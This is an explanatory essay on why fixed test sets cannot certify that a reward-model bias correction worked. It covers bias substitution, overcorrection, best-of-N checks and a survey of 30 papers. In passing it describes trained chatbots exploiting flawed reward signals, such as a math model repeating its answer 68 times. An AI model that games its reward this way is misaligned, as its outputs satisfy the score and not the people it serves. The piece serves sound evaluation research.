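Researchers usually test a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated this way can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or overcorrects.

The proof is an example in which a reward model scores an answer by adding up its quality, length and confidence. Only quality matters. The correction removes length, so the new score is quality plus confidence. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. The developer then trains four chatbots that differ only in how these features are correlated in their answers.

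Training raises the score, and it also raises any feature that tends to accompany a high score in the chatbot's own answers. With the features on a common scale and a convenient strength of training, removing length from the score changes every other feature by minus its correlation with length:

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
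| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality rises, but so does another bias |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The first two columns are correlations, and the effects compare training on the corrected score with training on the original one. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The test set, the reward model and the correction are identical in all four cases.
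2. Any score calculated from them is therefore identical too, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.
3. The four outcomes are different.
4. So no such score can tell the developer which outcome to expect.

In the third case, for example, the chatbot's longer answers are more hedged and slightly better. Rewarding length had favored those answers, so removing the reward makes the chatbot's answers more confident and slightly worse. The test set could not reveal this because its answers did not come from this chatbot.

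In the paper's example, length and confidence are positively correlated, so removing length also lowers confidence. The paper still calls this bias substitution, because its definition includes any change in a feature that shouldn't matter. That definition seems too broad, since less unwarranted confidence would be welcome.

By the theorem, fixed tests can't always identify the outcome, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with performance in reinforcement learning. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose between reward models, though it can't certify a correction.

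The result also assumes that the test answers don't come from the chatbot the developer is about to train. If they do, the developer can estimate the outcome without training by weighting each answer by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. This is importance weighting again, and it requires the same overlap.

Tests based only on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the effect on training is the same as doubling β, so the chatbot changes less.

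### Measuring the result of training

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome by training the same chatbot twice, once with the original score and once with the corrected one, and comparing the answers. Best-of-N selection can replace training in this test and takes less compute. Measuring whether true quality changed, and whether any other feature that shouldn't matter changed, is enough to pick the right row of the table.

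This requires several things:

- A measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as human judgement or an answer key.
- A list of the features that shouldn't matter, drawn up in advance.
- The same starting chatbot and the same β for both versions.
- Enough answers and training runs to distinguish real changes from chance.

The result is nearly true by definition, because these two measurements define the outcomes. It is useful mainly as a standard for what researchers should report. It covers only the listed features, so a developer who measures length, confidence and sycophancy can't rule out a new preference for bullet points. Because it compares averages, it would also miss a chatbot that became much too confident on some questions and much too timid on others.

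### Does retraining avoid the problem?

The limits of a fixed test set also apply to retraining, because none of the four steps depends on how the developer obtained the new score. The outcomes would have been the same if retraining on counterfactual pairs had produced a reward model that scored quality plus confidence.

On the test set itself, subtraction brings the feature's measured influence to zero and leaves that of the other features unchanged. Retraining, by contrast, may leave some of the targeted bias in place and alter other biases, but a benchmark then has some chance of detecting these side effects. For instance, the model retrained on OffsetBias data scored lower on pairs that test for a preference for familiar facts.

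Lamparth and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a developer corrects the bias by changing the preference data or the loss in direct preference optimisation. Their exact proof doesn't cover this case because there is no separate score to correct, but they expect the same conclusion to hold. The positive result does apply, since it depends only on the answers before and after.

The best-of-N results for RRM and CROME provide half of the evidence needed for the positive result. They measure the quality of the newly selected answers, but not whether those answers became more confident or sycophantic.

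That gap is common. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded by their standard:

- Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, local-regression calibration and projection, the evidence is the best-of-N test above.
- Twelve reported better quality after selection or training but didn't measure enough of the other features.
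- The remaining 13 didn't measure quality after selection or training at all.

After selection or training, none of the 30 measured stated confidence, the feature that rose in the length-penalty experiment. The standard is new and demanding, and many of the methods may well work. But their published results are also compatible with the bias having moved to another feature.

### Checks for each failure

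Different failures call for different checks:

| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The new answers lie outside the range of the data | Count how many are longer or shorter than any in the original data, and compare scores with human labels at each length |
| The correction removes differences between prompts | Calculate the within-prompt correlation, using many answers to each prompt |
| The correction removes real quality | Apply a quarter, half and three-quarters of it, and measure quality each time |
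| Another bias grows | Compare confidence, sycophancy, hedging and formatting after training with and without the correction |
| The correction suits only one chatbot | Repeat the test with a starting chatbot from another model family |
| The correction changes the scale of the scores | Compare the standard deviation of the scores before and after |
| The correction becomes outdated during training | Label new answers at regular intervals and compare their scores with the labels |

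The third check also shows whether a weaker correction would help. If half strength gives better results than no correction, the full version was too strong and the developer can reduce it. If every strength makes quality worse, the correction is probably removing useful information.

These checks need a measure of quality that doesn't share the evaluator's bias. For example, a judge that also penalizes long answers would score an overcorrected reward model well. The best-of-N tests above have a version of this problem, because their win rates were adjusted for length.

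Best-of-N selection is a practical first test of a correction because it doesn't require a training run. The test on AlpacaEval used 512 prompts with 64 answers each, or 32,768 answers, and a developer can reuse such a set to test any number of corrections. But selection can find only problems that already appear in the original model's answers. It would probably have missed the repetition in the mathematics model that learned to state its answer 68 times, because that model stated its answer fewer than two times on average before training. Finding such a problem requires training a model and having someone read its answers.
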